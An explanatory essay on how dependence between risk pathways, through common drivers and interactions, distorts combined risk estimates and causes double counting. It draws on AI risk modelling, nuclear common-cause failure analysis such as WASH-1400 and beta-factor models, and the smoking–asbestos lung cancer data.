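# Dependence between risk pathways: interaction effects and the double counting of common drivers

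## How risk models combine pathways and where independence misleads

Risk modelling means describing how a source of danger could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Engineers have used it for decades on nuclear plants and aircraft. Banks and insurers use it too, and more recently researchers have tried to apply it to advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

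Most such models split the disaster into parts because the parts are easier to estimate. An engineer may know quite well how often a pump fails, and a security specialist may have a decent guess at how often a certain kind of attack succeeds, but nobody can look up the yearly frequency of a civilisational collapse. Here, a pathway is a causal route from a source of danger to a harm, which the model treats as one item in a list of risks. A step is one of several events that must all happen for a pathway to end in harm.

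The easiest ways to combine the pathways and steps in a risk model assume that they are independent, but often they are not. A common driver is a factor that can change the probability of several pathways or steps at once, such as a drought, a recession or the spread of an AI capability from a few leading developers to many users. Pathways can also affect each other directly. This is called an interaction, and it happens when the occurrence of one pathway changes the probability of another or the damage it does. Touzet and colleagues observe that the published literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

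### Chains and lists

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) contains a small example with both ways of combining events. A reactor draws its water through one valve, fed by two pumps side by side. The water stops if the valve sticks closed or if both pumps fail. The two pump failures form a chain, where every event has to happen, and the tree joins them with an AND-gate. The stuck valve and the failure of both pumps form a list, where any one item is enough, and the tree joins them with an OR-gate.

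The simplest formula for a chain multiplies the probabilities of its steps:

P(all happen) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A risk estimate of this form is a multiplicative decomposition. The formula for a list takes a detour through the opposite outcome. Each event fails to happen with probability 1 − p, so multiplying those numbers gives the chance that none of them happens, and whatever remains is the chance that at least one does:

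P(at least one happens) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − p) for short

Both formulas require independence, which means that the occurrence of one event does not change the probability of the others. The marginal probability of an event B, written P(B), is its probability averaged over everything else that might happen. Its conditional probability, written P(B | A), is its probability given that another event A has happened. If A and B are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B). As an example where the two differ, the *Handbook* describes an overheating resistor, whose heat may well change the chance that a nearby transistor fails.

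Dependence does not rule out multiplication. The chain rule of probability holds for any events whatever:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use this rule in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI failures might escalate. They express the risk of a permanent loss through catastrophe as the probability of the catastrophe times the probability that the loss is permanent, given the catastrophe. They point out that this step does not require assuming independence. Touzet and colleagues report a similar formula from earlier work on AI risk, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it, given that it exists, and by the probability of harm, given misuse.

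Multiplying the probabilities along a chain is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Using marginal probabilities instead can make the result wrong, and this is easy to do without noticing. An expert asked "How likely is it that the safeguards fail?" will probably give the marginal probability, but the calculation requires the probability that the safeguards fail given that the attacker has already beaten everything in front of them.

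Even when a model's conditional probabilities are correct, a measure that changes one may also change another. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a safety measure may mostly prevent catastrophes from which people could have recovered, leaving the remaining ones worse on average. Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophe has a 10% chance and one in five catastrophes is permanent, so the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 2%. Better emergency services then cut the chance of a recoverable catastrophe by 5 percentage points and the chance of a permanent one by half a point. The total chance of catastrophe falls to 4.5%, but a third of that is permanent, so the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 1.5%. A modeller who updated the 10% but left the "one in five" unchanged would have reported 0.9%.

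### One driver behind three events

Suppose a country depends on electricity, communications and payments, and there is a 30% chance that a powerful hacking tool spreads widely in a given year. Each service has a 20% chance of a long outage that year if the tool spreads widely and a 2% chance if it does not. These numbers are illustrative.

The marginal probability of an outage is the same for each service:

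0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074, or 7.4%

A modeller who knows only that each of the three services has a 7.4% chance of an outage, and treats them as independent, will calculate the chance of at least one outage as 1 − 0.926³, or 20.6%. The chance of all three is then 0.074³, or 0.04%.

Neither figure is right. The tool is the only link between the services here, so once we know whether it is present, an outage in one service doesn't change the probability of an outage in the others. This is called conditional independence, and it allows us to multiply probabilities within each kind of year, but not across them. In a year with the tool, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. In a year without it, the chance is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 18.8%. The chance of all three outages is 0.3 × 0.2³ + 0.7 × 0.02³, or 0.24%.

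| Long outages in the year | If the services were independent | With the shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| Exactly one | 19.0% | 15.6% |
| Exactly two | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| All three | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| At least one | 20.6% | 18.8% |

The expected number of outages is 0.222 a year in both columns, but the driver concentrates them in fewer, worse years. Assuming independence therefore makes the estimate for a list, which needs only one outage, a little too high, and the estimate for a chain, which needs all three, too low by a factor of six.

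Applying the chain rule to the example explains the size of the chain error. Once the electricity has failed, the chance that the tool is in circulation rises from 30% to 81%, because most outages happen in years when it is. That raises the chance of a communications outage from 7.4% to 16.6%. If both have failed, the tool is almost certainly in circulation, and the chance of a payments outage is 19.6%. The product 0.074 × 0.166 × 0.196 is the correct 0.24%. The independent calculation used 7.4% at every step, without accounting for how each outage makes it more likely that the tool is in circulation.

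A model that assumes independence averages each pathway's probability over the shared driver and then multiplies the averages, when it should multiply the probabilities at each value of the driver and then average the products. With more than one driver, these calculations become hard to track, and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by arrows, are partly a way to organise them. Copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions into one, can impose a chosen dependence without specifying its cause.

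Fixing an event does not always make the rest independent, though. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints that a catastrophe might lead to: extinction, the collapse of civilisation beyond recovery, and the permanent loss of human control over the future. They decline to multiply the chances of avoiding each, even after conditioning on the same catastrophe, because the endpoints overlap and share causes. Even if we know that a catastrophe has happened, we may not know how severe it was, and its severity would still link the three.

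The direction of the two errors is not an accident of the numbers. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a report from Boeing's research laboratories, studied a strong form of positive dependence that they named association. Take any two quantities that can only rise or stay level as the variables rise. If no such pair has a negative covariance, which would mean a tendency to move in opposite directions, the variables are associated. For events, Esary and colleagues proved two inequalities:

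P(all happen) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(none happens) ≥ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For associated events, multiplying the marginal probabilities therefore never overstates the chance that all of them occur. Multiplying the (1 − p) terms likewise never overstates the chance that none occurs, so the formula 1 − ∏(1 − p) never understates the chance that at least one does.

The outages are associated. Esary and colleagues proved that independent variables are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are too. The journal version, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), covers random variables in general, whereas the earlier Boeing report covered only those that take finitely many values. Each year can be modeled as four independent draws, one for whether the tool spreads and one for each service's own luck. The tool makes every outage more likely,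 so each outage is a non-decreasing function of those draws.

The condition that the driver pushes everything the same way matters for AI because, as Touzet and colleagues mention, advances in capability might enable more sophisticated cyberattacks while also improving defenders' tools. Suppose the payment companies use the hacking tool to find and repair their own flaws, so that their outage risk is 2% in years when the tool spreads and 9.7% in years when it does not. Their overall outage risk is still 7.4%. But electricity and payments now fail in the same year only 0.26% of the time, compared with 0.55% under independence, and the chance that at least one fails is 14.5%, compared with 14.3% under independence. Assuming independence now overstates the chance that both fail and understates the chance that at least one does, the reverse of what happens when the driver raises both risks.

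Most real models combine chains and lists, and for these mixtures no general rule determines whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk. Huseby and Dahl draw this conclusion in *STK3405*, a reliability course at the University of Oslo, from inequalities for series and parallel systems. When components are associated, a series system, which works only if every component works, has a higher reliability than a calculation assuming independence would give, while a parallel system, which works as long as any component does, has a lower one. For an arbitrary structure, they write, one cannot say for certain what effect a mistaken assumption of independence will have.

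Assuming independence can understate or overstate the total risk, depending on how many pathways are on the list. Suppose a disaster needs two particular services to fail in the same year. There are several such pairs, no service is in more than one pair, and all the services are exposed to the hacking tool at the same odds as before. With two pairs, independence gives a 1.1% chance of at least one disaster, but the true figure is 2.4%. With a hundred pairs, independence gives 42% and the true figure is 32%. Independence understates the chance that both services in a pair fail, and this error dominates when the list is short. Treating the pairs as independent of each other overstates the chance of at least one disaster, because nearly all the disasters fall in the same 30% of years. This second error outweighs the first as the list grows. It would be hard to tell just from looking at a model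 whether it understates or overstates the risk.

### When one outage causes another

In the example so far, no outage has affected another. Now suppose electricity and communications have no common driver, but a long power outage triples the risk of a communications failure. Power fails in 7.4% of years. Communications fail in 7.4% of the years when the power stays on and in 22.2% of the years when it fails.

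Joint failure becomes three times as likely, rising from 0.55% to 1.6% of years. The marginal probability of a communications outage goes from 7.4% to 8.5%, and the expected number of outages in the two services from 0.148 to 0.159. Yet the chance of at least one outage stays exactly where it was, at 14.3%. One can see why by splitting that chance up:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The formula does not include the effect of A on B. Communications become more fragile only in years when the power has already failed, and those already count as bad years. Reinforcement between two listed catastrophes therefore makes bad years worse without making them more frequent, so the common remark that risks are worse than they look because they reinforce each other needs some care.

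The picture changes if the trigger is some lesser event that is not itself on the list. Say that brief power cuts, too short to qualify as long outages, hit the country in 30% of years, and that these also triple the risk to communications. The probability of a long communications outage is then

0.7 × 7.4% + 0.3 × 22.2% = 11.8%

and if long power outages have no connection with any of this, the chance of at least one long outage rises from 14.3% to 18.4%. Here the reinforcement really does raise the total, and a modeller who estimated each service in isolation would miss it.

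Touzet and colleagues describe something similar in phishing, where attackers can use what they learn from the first hundred failed attempts to design the next one. A count of breaches omits these failures, even though they raise the odds of a later breach. A naive model that treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed therefore understates the risk that an attacker eventually gets through. This does not contradict the positive dependence theorem, which assumes correct marginals, because the naive model's marginal probability of success for later attempts is too low.

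Sienicki and Sienicki use the term common-mode failure for a shared weakness that brings down several services under similar conditions, and propagation for disruption in one service that contributes to failure in another. They add that the two can occur together, and that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. In the outage example, when the hacking tool is the only link, power outages have no effect on the risk to communications. Yet communications fail in 16.6% of years when the power has failed and in 6.7% of the other years, so an analyst with good records and no knowledge of the tool might easily conclude that power outages multiply that risk by two and a half. Fully protecting the power grid would leave the communications risk at 7.4%, whereas in the propagation example it would reduce the risk from 8.5% to 7.4%. Analysts cannot distinguish common-mode failure from propagation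 using only records of which services failed together; they also need to know, or find out, how the services work.

Insurers have a commercial interest in this question because correlated claims can ruin them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, sorts the sources of accumulated losses into single points of failure, correlation from a shared external trigger, and systemic risk from interactions across the wider population of agents. A court ruling that expands developers' liability would be a shared trigger, which this report calls a common driver, because it would raise losses for many policyholders who have never dealt with each other. Trouble that starts between two banks' agents would be a systemic risk, which this report calls an interaction.

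### Why expected losses still add up

For one important quantity, dependence does not matter at all. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses from the three services, then the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses:

E[L₁ + L₂ + L₃] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + E[L₃]

Sienicki and Sienicki state this identity for AI risk and stress that it does not require independence. Suppose every long outage costs $10 billion. Each service then contributes an average of $0.74 billion a year, for a total of $2.22 billion. The hacking tool does not change this total. A government that cares only about average yearly cost could add up the averages for each risk without asking how the risks depend on each other.

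It does need to meet two conditions. The first is that every entry must be a true marginal, averaged over everything the rest of the system might do. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that expectations must come from the interacting system and cannot be carried over unchanged from isolated scenarios. When frequent brief power cuts are included, the correct entry for communications is 11.8%, whereas a study of the communications network alone would have given 7.4%.

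I find it useful to set a disagreement in the literature beside this condition.

Touzet and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, reject approaches that simply add up individual failure probabilities. The *Fault Tree Handbook* treats the same sum as a conservative estimate that never falls below the true chance of at least one failure. Both positions hold because they concern different inputs. The sum is a safe upper limit if it uses true marginal probabilities, but it can be too low if the probabilities come from studies of each system in isolation. For electricity and communications, adding the isolated figures gives 7.4% + 7.4% = 14.8%, while the true chance of at least one long outage, with the brief power cuts included, is 18.4%.

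The combined harm also has to equal the sum of the separate harms. Suppose that two or more outages in the same year cost $100 billion altogether, because repair crews cannot phone each other and nobody can pay them. Because the outages bunch together, assuming independence gives an expected cost of about $3.5 billion a year, when the true figure is about $4.8 billion. For a harm that can happen only once, the error is an overestimate. If each of three pathways would end in human extinction, a second one adds no further harm, so the expected loss depends on the chance that at least one occurs. In the example that chance is 18.8%, while adding the separate probabilities gives 22.2%.

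An average also doesn't show the spread around it. The chance of two or more outages in a year is 1.6% under independence and 3.2% with the driver, even though the expected cost is $2.22 billion in both cases when costs simply add. That difference would matter a great deal to an insurer with reserves for only one outage.

### Three different errors called double counting

Double counting means counting the same event, harm or causal contribution more than once in a total. People use the term for overlapping categories, for a driver whose effect enters the model twice, and for adding probabilities without subtracting their overlap. These problems have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

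Overlapping categories are a fault in the list of risks itself. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss seven broad, overlapping classes of AI-related harm, including dependence on critical infrastructure and cyber instability. A cyberattack that brings down the power grid belongs in both of these. If a modeller enters the same outage under each heading with a probability of 7.4%, the sum is 14.8%, and the formula for independent events gives 14.3%. The correct probability is 7.4%, because there is only one event. Expected losses can be added even when risks are dependent, but the total here would still be double the correct value because it counts the same loss twice.

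Fault tree analysts remove repeated entries before they attach any numbers. They write the tree as a logical expression and simplify it with rules such as "C and C is just C". In one example in the *Handbook*, the same three failures recur on different branches, and the tree reduces to "C, or both A and B". This works when the repeated entries carry the same label. It is harder with broad verbal categories, where nobody may notice that two headings describe the same event. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observe that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem, and propose treating each set as an approximation to a true set that does not depend on the method. A modeller can therefore test a model by splitting one item into two, or merging two into one, and checking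 that the total stays the same.

An analyst can count a driver's effect twice even when every category is distinct. The 7.4% estimate for each outage already includes the 30% chance that the hacking tool spreads. Suppose a second analyst learns that the tool makes outages ten times as likely and applies that factor to the 7.4%. The new estimate is 0.3 × 74% + 0.7 × 7.4%, or 27.4%, nearly four times the correct figure. The analyst should have applied the factor to the 2% rate for years without the tool.

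Analysts can just as easily make the opposite mistake and leave out the tool's effect. If the 2% comes from historical records that predate the tool, and everyone assumes that someone else has allowed for it, the calculated chance of at least one outage is 5.9% when it should be 18.8%. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), guidance for analysts of nuclear plants, warns that analysts who add a general allowance for shared causes must know which dependencies the plant model already represents explicitly, or they risk omissions, double counting or both. The remedy is mostly to record what each number already includes.

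With the overlap in a plain sum, the entries themselves are all correct. The three outages are distinct events, each has a true marginal of 7.4%, and the total of 22.2% is a perfectly good expected number of outages, 0.222 a year. It is wrong only as the probability of at least one outage, because it counts a year with two outages twice and a year with three outages three times. The correction subtracts the probability of each pair and adds back the probability of all three:

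22.2% − 3 × 1.23% + 0.24% = 18.8%

The *Handbook* calls the uncorrected sum the rare event approximation and puts its error at within about ten percent when each event has a probability below 0.1. The independent outages fit this, since the sum of 22.2% is 8% above the correct 20.6%. With the shared driver, the sum is 18% too high, although the probability of each outage is unchanged. The *Handbook*'s chapter on fault trees claims high accuracy for the approximation only when events are independent and have low probability. Without any information about the dependence, the individual probabilities only confine the answer to a range, here from 7.4% if the outages always coincide to 22.2% if they never do.

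## Reactor backup systems that fail from one cause

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts. Designers provide several cooling systems, and several sources of power to run them, so that a single breakdown does not lead to a meltdown. The safety of the plant then depends on how likely the backups are to fail together. In the early 1970s nobody could estimate that probability directly from experience, because no commercial water-cooled reactor in the United States had melted its fuel.

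The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first systematic attempt to calculate the probability of a large reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed about 60 people, who took three years and spent about four million dollars. An official study in 1957 had estimated only how much damage a large accident might do, because calculating its probability did not seem feasible then.

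### How WASH-1400 combined failures

The analysts started with an event that could set off an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe. They then drew an event tree, which runs forward in time and splits at each safety system according to whether that system works. One path might run from the burst pipe through a failure of the emergency pumps to a melted core. To get the probability of each split, they drew a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the valve faults, pump faults and human errors that could have caused it. They took failure rates from reactor records where there were any, and otherwise from similar equipment in other industries or from engineers' judgement.

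The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the study, gives the final estimate for a core melt as 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000 years of operating a reactor. The study estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

Small numbers like this come largely from multiplying probabilities. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a hundred, its probability is one in a million. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, point out that such a design also lets engineers learn from partial failures. Over ten thousand occasions, the accident has only a 1% chance of happening, while each of the three failures occurs about a hundred times. If a single cause produces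 all three failures together, the accident is more likely than one in a million and engineers don't get the warning that partial failures provide.

WASH-1400 argued that every component's failure probability comes partly from independent causes and partly from shared ones, and that the analysis should allow for this throughout. But there was often no way to calculate the shared part, so the report used a shortcut that critics named the square-root bounding model. It multiplied an estimate that was surely too low by one that was surely too high, and used the square root of the product.

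The NRC's seven-member review group, which included both critics and defenders of the study, examined the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail. These rods stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. About once in 10,000 attempts, a rod fails to go in. For its low estimate, WASH-1400 assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives 10⁻¹² for all three. For its high estimate, it assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all three do, which gives 10⁻⁶. It then took the square root of the product of the two estimates, which gives 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

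Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They called the low estimate absurd and saw no reason to think that the truth lay midway between it and the high estimate on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times higher. Taking the square root also reintroduces the independence assumption. With five rods instead of three, the low estimate would fall to 10⁻²⁰ and the final answer to 10⁻¹³, even if the chance of a shared failure had not changed.

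The only real evidence came from a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, in which the system that inserts the rods did not work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, and from it the review group derived a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time a plant needs the system, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure. A single event is weak evidence, although this one occurred at an actual reactor.

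The review group also objected to how WASH-1400 selected accidents. WASH-1400 allowed for shared causes only in sequences that ordinary analysis had already found reasonably likely. A sequence that needs several failures drops out early because its calculated probability is tiny when the failures are treated as independent, and nobody then checks whether a single fire could cause all of them.

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk. Shared causes probably made its figures too low, but regulators' cautious assumptions and the failure to give credit for operators who improvise made them too high. The group said only that the true uncertainty was wider than a factor of five. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a reply based on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argued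 that the results were most likely pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The NRC disavowed the study's executive summary, according to the agency's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. But the review group judged fault trees a sound method and wanted the NRC to use them more, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever establish with high confidence that meltdowns were as rare as hoped.

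### A fire and a flood

The reviewers had a recent example of backup systems failing from one cause. On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the sealing foam around some electrical cables. Safety rules required the cables of redundant systems to run separately so that a fire in one tray could not disable both a system and its backup, but the plant had broken those rules. The fire disabled various systems that were supposed to be independent, and after five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven of the reactor's pressure relief valves. Their only remaining source of water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small for the job. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

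The final version of WASH-1400 added a fire of this kind and found that it made no significant difference to the overall result. It also estimated how likely the accident had been to go worse. Seven of the valves had failed early and the last four after five and a half hours. WASH-1400 treated the failure time of those four as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But as Lewis and colleagues explain, the four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the operators had used the valves so often. By WASH-1400's method, a car that has just used up a full tank in 250 miles would have about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

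*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a blog post by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that a 1982 NRC study of events from 1969 to 1979 ranked the fire second in severity, after the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The review group thought that the best protection against shared causes was to deal with each cause directly, since most were known. Its list included fires, earthquakes, massive electrical failure, floods and tsunamis. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded the buildings, and only one of the site's thirteen generators kept supplying power. A few of the others stayed dry but could not supply power because the water had reached the electrical panels that connected them to the plant. Three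 reactors melted down. If each generator had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of losing a given twelve would be 10⁻²⁴.

### The beta-factor model

The beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, lets an analyst account for shared causes without listing them. It is the fraction β of each component's failures that come from events that disable the whole group. The remaining failures, a fraction 1 − β, are independent. These shared events are more drastic than the hacking tool in the outage example, which only raised the odds of each outage. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026), the beta factor is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

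Take two generators that each fail 1% of the time, so p = 0.01. If they are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor, there are two ways to lose both. Either the shared event happens, with probability βp, or each generator fails for a reason of its own:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1, this is 0.1% from the shared event plus 0.0081% from independent failures, or about 0.11%. That is eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent.

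A third generator changes only the independent term, whose exponent rises from two to three:

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.1% + 0.00007%

If the generators failed independently, adding a third would make a total failure a hundred times less likely. Here it only lowers the probability from 0.108% to 0.100%, and adding more generators could not bring it below 0.1%. The owner would do better to keep two generators and make them less alike, for example by moving one uphill. If that halves β to 0.05, the chance of losing both drops to 0.059%.

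The result therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure. Lagos and Ávila give generic values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. As β increases from 1% to 10%, the chance of losing both generators rises from 0.02% to 0.11%.

### Thin data and the alpha-factor model

Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, explain why data on joint failures are so scarce. Plants usually log failures component by component, which gives plenty of data on how often one pump or generator breaks down. Joint failures are rare, and those involving three or more components are often missing from the records. Researchers working for the NRC had too little real data to judge whether the beta factor or one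 of four rival estimators was best, so they had to generate artificial failure records by computer.

The beta-factor model also cannot represent a shared cause that disables only two of three generators. The alpha-factor model can, because it sorts failure events by how many components they involved and defines αⱼ as the fraction that involved exactly j. Suppose that records from groups of three generators contain 200 failure events, of which 184 involved one generator, 13 involved two and 3 involved all three. Then α₁ is 92%, α₂ is 6.5% and α₃ is 1.5%.

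These are fractions of events, and the analyst needs fractions of each generator's own failures. The 200 events contain 184 + 26 + 9 = 219 generator failures, of which 9, or 4.1%, belong to triple events. If a generator fails 1% of the time, a triple event therefore happens 0.041% of the time. Double events account for 26 of the 219, or 0.119%, which splits evenly between the generator's two possible partners. The general formula, for a group of k components that each fail at a total rate qₜ, gives the rate qⱼ at which one particular set of j components fails together:

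qⱼ = j αⱼ qₜ / [C(k − 1, j − 1) × (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + kαₖ)]

where C(k − 1, j − 1) is the number of sets of size j that a given component belongs to.

In this example, a particular pair of generators fails together 0.11% of the time, the same as in the beta-factor model with β = 0.1. All three fail together only 0.043% of the time, compared with 0.100% in that model, so the third generator adds more protection than the beta-factor model implies.

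That conclusion rests on three events out of 200, and real records can be a good deal worse. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a group of four components with 36 recorded failure events, 35 involving one component and one involving two. No event involved three or four. Taken at face value, the data put the chance of a fourfold failure at zero, which nobody believes, so analysts combine the data with a prior, an estimate they held beforehand. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

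estimate of αⱼ = (nⱼ + s tⱼ) / (N + s)

Here nⱼ is the number of events with j failures, N is the total number of events, tⱼ is the prior estimate, and s is the weight given to the prior, measured in observations. An analyst who thought beforehand that 0.5% of events would disable all four components, and gave this the weight of ten observations, estimates 0.1%. One who thought all four outcomes equally likely, and gave this the weight of four observations, estimates 2.5%, more than twenty times as much from the same data. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming" and propose carrying a range of priors through the whole calculation, so that the result is also a range. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had similarly recommended bounds instead of single numbers.

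### The same β with different disasters

A better estimate of β would not determine how larger groups of components fail together, because β describes only pairs. It is the fraction of a component's failures caused by events that also disable a given other component. Lagos and Ávila adjusted six models of shared failure to the same β and found that the models agree exactly for any two components but not for 30.

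| Pairwise β | Average number failing together at the first failure, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 to 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 to 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 to 15.0 |

The low figures come from applying the beta-factor model to the whole system. Most failures in this model hit one component, but occasionally a shared shock disables all 30. The high figures come from a binomial model, in which shocks are frequent and each component independently survives or fails each one. At β = 5%, a shock typically disables one or two components, and the chance that it disables all 30 is 0.05³⁰, which is effectively zero. The binomial model therefore has the larger average batch but almost never loses every component, so an analyst who looked only at averages would wrongly rank it as more likely to produce a total failure.

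The disagreement appears with as few as three generators. Suppose a shock occurs on 10% of occasions and gives each generator a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. Each generator still fails 1% of the time, and a given pair still fails together 0.1% of the time.

| Chance that every generator fails | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
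| Beta-factor model, β = 0.1 | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| Alpha-factor model, 200 events as above | 0.109% | 0.043% |
| Binomial shocks | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The last three rows would be hard to distinguish using data from plants with two generators, though they differ tenfold in how much a third generator would help. An engineer can sometimes choose among them by considering the cause of the failures. A flood that fills the basement is close to a lethal shock for everything in it, whereas hot weather might stop only some of the generators.

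### Counting a shared system several times

When analysts know the shared cause, they can draw it in the fault tree. Suppose both generators take fuel from one supply, S, which fails 0.1% of the time. The engines, A and B, each fail on their own 0.9% of the time, so each generator fails about 1% of the time. Both generators fail if (A or S) fails and (B or S) fails. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives 0.01%, which is wrong because a failure of S stops both generators.

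The four combinations are A and B, A and S, S and B, and S and S. Boolean reduction, the logical simplification in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, turns "S and S" into S. It also deletes "A and S" and "S and B", because S is enough by itself. This leaves S, or A and B, with a probability of 0.1% + 0.0081%, about 0.108%. This matches the beta-factor result, since the fuel supply now accounts for a tenth of each generator's failures.

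Ignoring the shared fuel supply made the loss of both generators look eleven times less likely than it is. Higher up the same tree, counting the fuel supply more than once can cause the opposite error. Suppose that, with the grid down, the core overheats if the plant loses any one of three functions: injecting water, removing heat or relieving pressure. Each function needs power from the generators and also has a 0.02% chance of failing for a reason of its own. An analyst who lists the failure combinations function by function writes down S three times and "A and B" three times, along with the three separate faults. These nine entries add up to 0.384%. Boolean reduction removes the duplicates, leaving five entries that add up to 0.168%. The duplicates therefore make overheating look more than twice as likely as it is.

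Software performs this reduction routinely, but it cannot detect a cause that is counted both as a named event in the tree and within β. The International Atomic Energy Agency warns about this kind of double counting. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* therefore uses the term common cause failure only for dependent failures whose causes the tree does not already show as events. If the records behind β = 0.1 include fuel failures, and the analyst applies it to a tree that contains S, the calculated chance of losing both generators is about 0.21%, nearly double the correct figure. The analyst has to remove the fuel failures from the records before estimating β. With records like the 36 events that Troffaes and colleagues discuss, where only one event involved more than one component, removing them could leave no joint failures from which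 to estimate β.

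## Smoking, asbestos and shares of blame that exceed 100%

Engineers rarely see two backup systems fail together, so they estimate the link between the failures from very little data. Epidemiologists can often observe how two causes of a disease combine, by comparing people exposed to one, the other, both or neither. They have more difficulty working out how much of the disease to blame on each cause.

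Lung cancer among asbestos workers is the usual example. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), in *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, compared US insulation workers with men who had not been exposed to asbestos. A Virginia Commonwealth University teaching sheet, *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, reprints their results. A man-year is one man followed for one year.

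| Exposure | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years | Ratio to the unexposed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 | 1.0 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 5.2 |
| Smoking only | 123 | 10.9 |
| Both | 602 | 53.2 |

### Why the shares overlap

An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have happened without a given exposure. If the workers who smoked had never done so, their death rate would presumably have been 58, like that of the other asbestos workers. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, it would have been 123. The two fractions are:

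Smoking: (602 − 58) / 602 = 90%

Asbestos: (602 − 123) / 602 = 80%

They add up to 170%, and neither is wrong. Each describes what would happen if one exposure disappeared and the other stayed.

Splitting up the 602 deaths shows the overlap. About 11 would have happened anyway, asbestos alone adds 47, and smoking alone adds 112. The other 432 happen only when a man has both exposures, so removing either one prevents them, and both fractions include them. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review, splits a 53-fold risk the same way, in multiples of the unexposed rate, with 1 for the base, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the two together.

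Removing both exposures would prevent 98% of the deaths. The sum of their separate shares is 72 percentage points higher because it counts 432 deaths twice. Similarly, adding the probabilities of the three outages counted a year with two outages twice.

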